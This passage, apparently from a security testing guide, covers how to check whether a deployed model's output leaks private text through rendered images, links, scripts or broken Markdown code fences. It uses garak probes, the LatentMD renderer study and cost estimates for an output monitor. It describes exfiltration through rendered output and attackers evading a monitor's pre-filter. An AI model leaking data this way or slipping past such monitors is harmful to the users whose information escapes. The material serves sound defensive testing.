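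Several probes concern displayed output. Some test whether the model will write scripts, terminal control codes, invisible characters, or images or links that carry private text. Others test whether it will repeat EICAR, GTUBE and GTphish, harmless strings for testing virus, spam and phishing filters. As of March 2026, the list in NVIDIA's documentation had no probe for QR codes or pictures made of characters, so an operator has to write those tests.

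The detectors that garak uses for images, links and scripts mostly search the response for patterns, and they don't render it or monitor network traffic. A response that garak marks as a failure may therefore be harmless in a chat window that blocks outside images. A pass may mean only that the model didn't include the image in that test.

Published results need the same caution. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2026) records that the model Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 passed 175 of 256 attempts (68.4%) on one image-leak probe. That score measures what the model writes, and the result could be quite different when the output is displayed in Slack or an email. Another entry records that a small model, rnj-1-instruct, passed six of seven attempts (85.7%) on a script probe. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 97%, assuming the attempts were independent.

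A scanner can also misjudge the responses it collects. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand and compared their labels with the verdicts of four scanners. The version of garak current at the time had the highest error rate in detecting successful attacks, at 37%. The garak project now scores some of its detectors against labelled responses, as its *Detector Quality Metrics* explains, but hasn't evaluated them all.

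garak is still useful to the library as a source of material. It saves every response, so the tester can display the saved responses on each surface in an isolated browser that blocks outgoing requests and records each attempt.

### LatentMD's real renderers

*LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) shows how to do this on a large scale. It studies an accidental fault in Markdown, which marks the start and end of a code sample with lines of backticks. Models sometimes wrap a whole answer in such a pair and put more code samples inside it. If the inner and outer lines are the same length, the end of the first inner sample also ends the wrapper, and the renderer treats the rest of the answer as live formatting. An image included only as example code could then load.

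The researchers collected 19,128 complete answers from nine models and used a text check to sort them into correct answers and three kinds of failure. They passed every answer through four real renderers and compared the result with the structure the model had evidently intended. A manual check of a sample confirmed every corruption the program had flagged in that sample.

| Verdict of the text check | Answers | Visibly corrupted when rendered |
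|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8,449 | 12.1% |
| Wrapper closes too early | 1,735 | 93.7% |
| A code sample never closes | 2,281 | About 67%, a lower bound |
| Inner and outer markers clash in length | 6,663 | 94% |

So about 94% of the failures in two groups were visible, and about 88% across all three. The text check had passed the 8,449 answers in the first row, but one in eight still came out wrong. All of the corrupted answers contained code samples within code samples, and 41% of the answers with such nesting were corrupted. Lee and Kang discovered what their text check misses only because they also rendered answers that had passed it. The library should likewise render a share of the answers that its filter passes.

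They also ran the answers through three programs that extract code for reuse. When the markers clashed in length, even the best program failed to recover the intended code in 99.8% of cases. In one case, a user asked for a file of presentation slides. The answer looked plausible on screen, but the extracted file held only about half the slides. If a program will act on the output, the tester has to check what the program receives as well as what appears on screen.

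The four renderers' corruption rates differed by at most 0.2 percentage points for any kind of answer, but this doesn't show that testing one renderer is enough. The renderers could have corrupted different answers at similar rates, and these faults concern a basic rule that standard Markdown and GitHub's version share. The faults were also accidental, whereas an attacker looks for the rare text that two programs read differently, as happened in EchoLeak.

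The choice of prompts affected the fault rate much more than the choice of renderer. More than half of the answers in the main test had one of the three faults, partly because a third of the prompts required the model to wrap its whole answer. Lee and Kang then took 248 requests from logs of real conversations, and only 1.97% of the answers from 16 models were faulty. The rate in general traffic is probably even lower, because they picked requests likely to produce code samples. An artificial test can also underestimate faults. Five newer models wrapped at most 0.6% of their answers in the part of the main test where wrapping was optional, but between 5% and 14% on the real requests.

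### The errors in a million answers

Error rates from a test set have to be converted into errors per day. In an invented example, a large assistant gives a million answers a day, of which 2,000 contain character grids, and 10 of those grids are harmful. The monitor's image check catches 90% of harmful answers, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones and takes 0.2 seconds per answer.

If the operator runs the check on the grids alone, it catches 9 harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the other 1,990, or about 20. If the operator runs it on everything, it still catches 9, because every harmful answer in this example is a grid, but it wrongly flags about 10,000. The computing time rises from 400 seconds to 200,000, or about 56 hours. A person who spent one minute on each flagged answer would need half an hour in the first case and 167 hours in the second.

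The 1% false-alarm rate may be too high an estimate for plain prose, which looks nothing like a QR code. But even if the check wrongly flagged only one in 50,000 of the other 998,000 answers, running it on them would double the number of false alarms.

A single quality score can mislead for the same reason. garak ranks its detectors by F1, the same combined score as in the QR-code experiments. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, this check would score 0.94, and garak labels anything above 0.8 "excellent". The same check scores 0.46 on the day's grids and 0.002 on all the day's answers, which is far into the lowest category, "critical". The score drops because harmful answers are much rarer there, not because the check works less well.

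### When the first test misses a grid

The calculation so far assumes that the first test finds every grid. If it finds only 80% of them, the image check catches 7.2 of the 10 harmful ones on average, and the number that get through each day rises from 1 to 2.8.

The operator could loosen the first test until it finds 98% of the grids, but the test would then send 20,000 answers a day for rendering, most of them harmless tables and code.

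| Answers rendered | Harmful answers caught, of 10 | False alarms | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 grids | 9 | 20 | 400 seconds |
| All 1,000,000 answers | 9 | 10,000 | 56 hours |
| 80% of the grids | 7.2 | 16 | 320 seconds |
| 98% of the grids and many other answers | 8.8 | 200 | 67 minutes |

The last row is probably the best realistic choice. It needs only an hour of computing, and 200 false alarms in a million answers are tolerable if each one only replaces a picture with a short notice. It would be a poor choice if every alarm blocked the whole answer or required human review.

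These averages assume that the first test misses grids at random. An attacker who learns what the test checks for can evade it more often, so a test that caught 80% of old cases may catch fewer new ones.

The operator also can't easily find these misses by inspecting live traffic. The 80% test misses about 2 harmful answers a day, among some 998,000 that nobody renders. A random sample of 1,000 of these a day would include a harmful one about every 500 days. The operator can learn much more by regularly sending known test cases through the whole system and counting how many come out.

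### What to require before approval

A reviewer can turn all this into conditions that the operator has to meet before launch:

- Results for every surface in the inventory, with the product and version. An average can hide a mail program that fails every test. For an exact rule, such as "no images from unapproved sites", one unapproved request is enough to reject the surface.
- The number of harmful cases behind every detection rate. If a check catches all *n* of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Thirty successes therefore allow for a miss rate of 10%, and it takes 300 to bring that down to 1%. Ten copies of one case in different colours count as little more than one case.
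- False alarms per day at the expected traffic, with separate figures for ordinary answers and look-alikes, and an account of what the reader sees after each.
- The typical delay and the delay for the slowest 1% of answers, with separate figures for prose and for answers that need rendering. The library might accept two seconds for a character grid but not for a sentence about opening hours.
- A demonstration of what happens when the monitor fails. The tester should stop it halfway through an answer, overload it and make its browser crash. Anything that needs rendering should stay blocked, including after a restart. The failure should also appear in a log that someone reads, in line with OWASP's advice to log and monitor model output.
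- A full retest after every update to a client, a Markdown or diagram library, the browser, the filter or the model. The test has to include features in combination, because ChatGPT's preview and its maths component were each harmless alone. A few cases per feature will reveal only large changes. Lee and Kang calculated that eight prompts for each setting would have a 93% chance of detecting a fall in a success rate from 86% to 6%, while three would have no chance at all.
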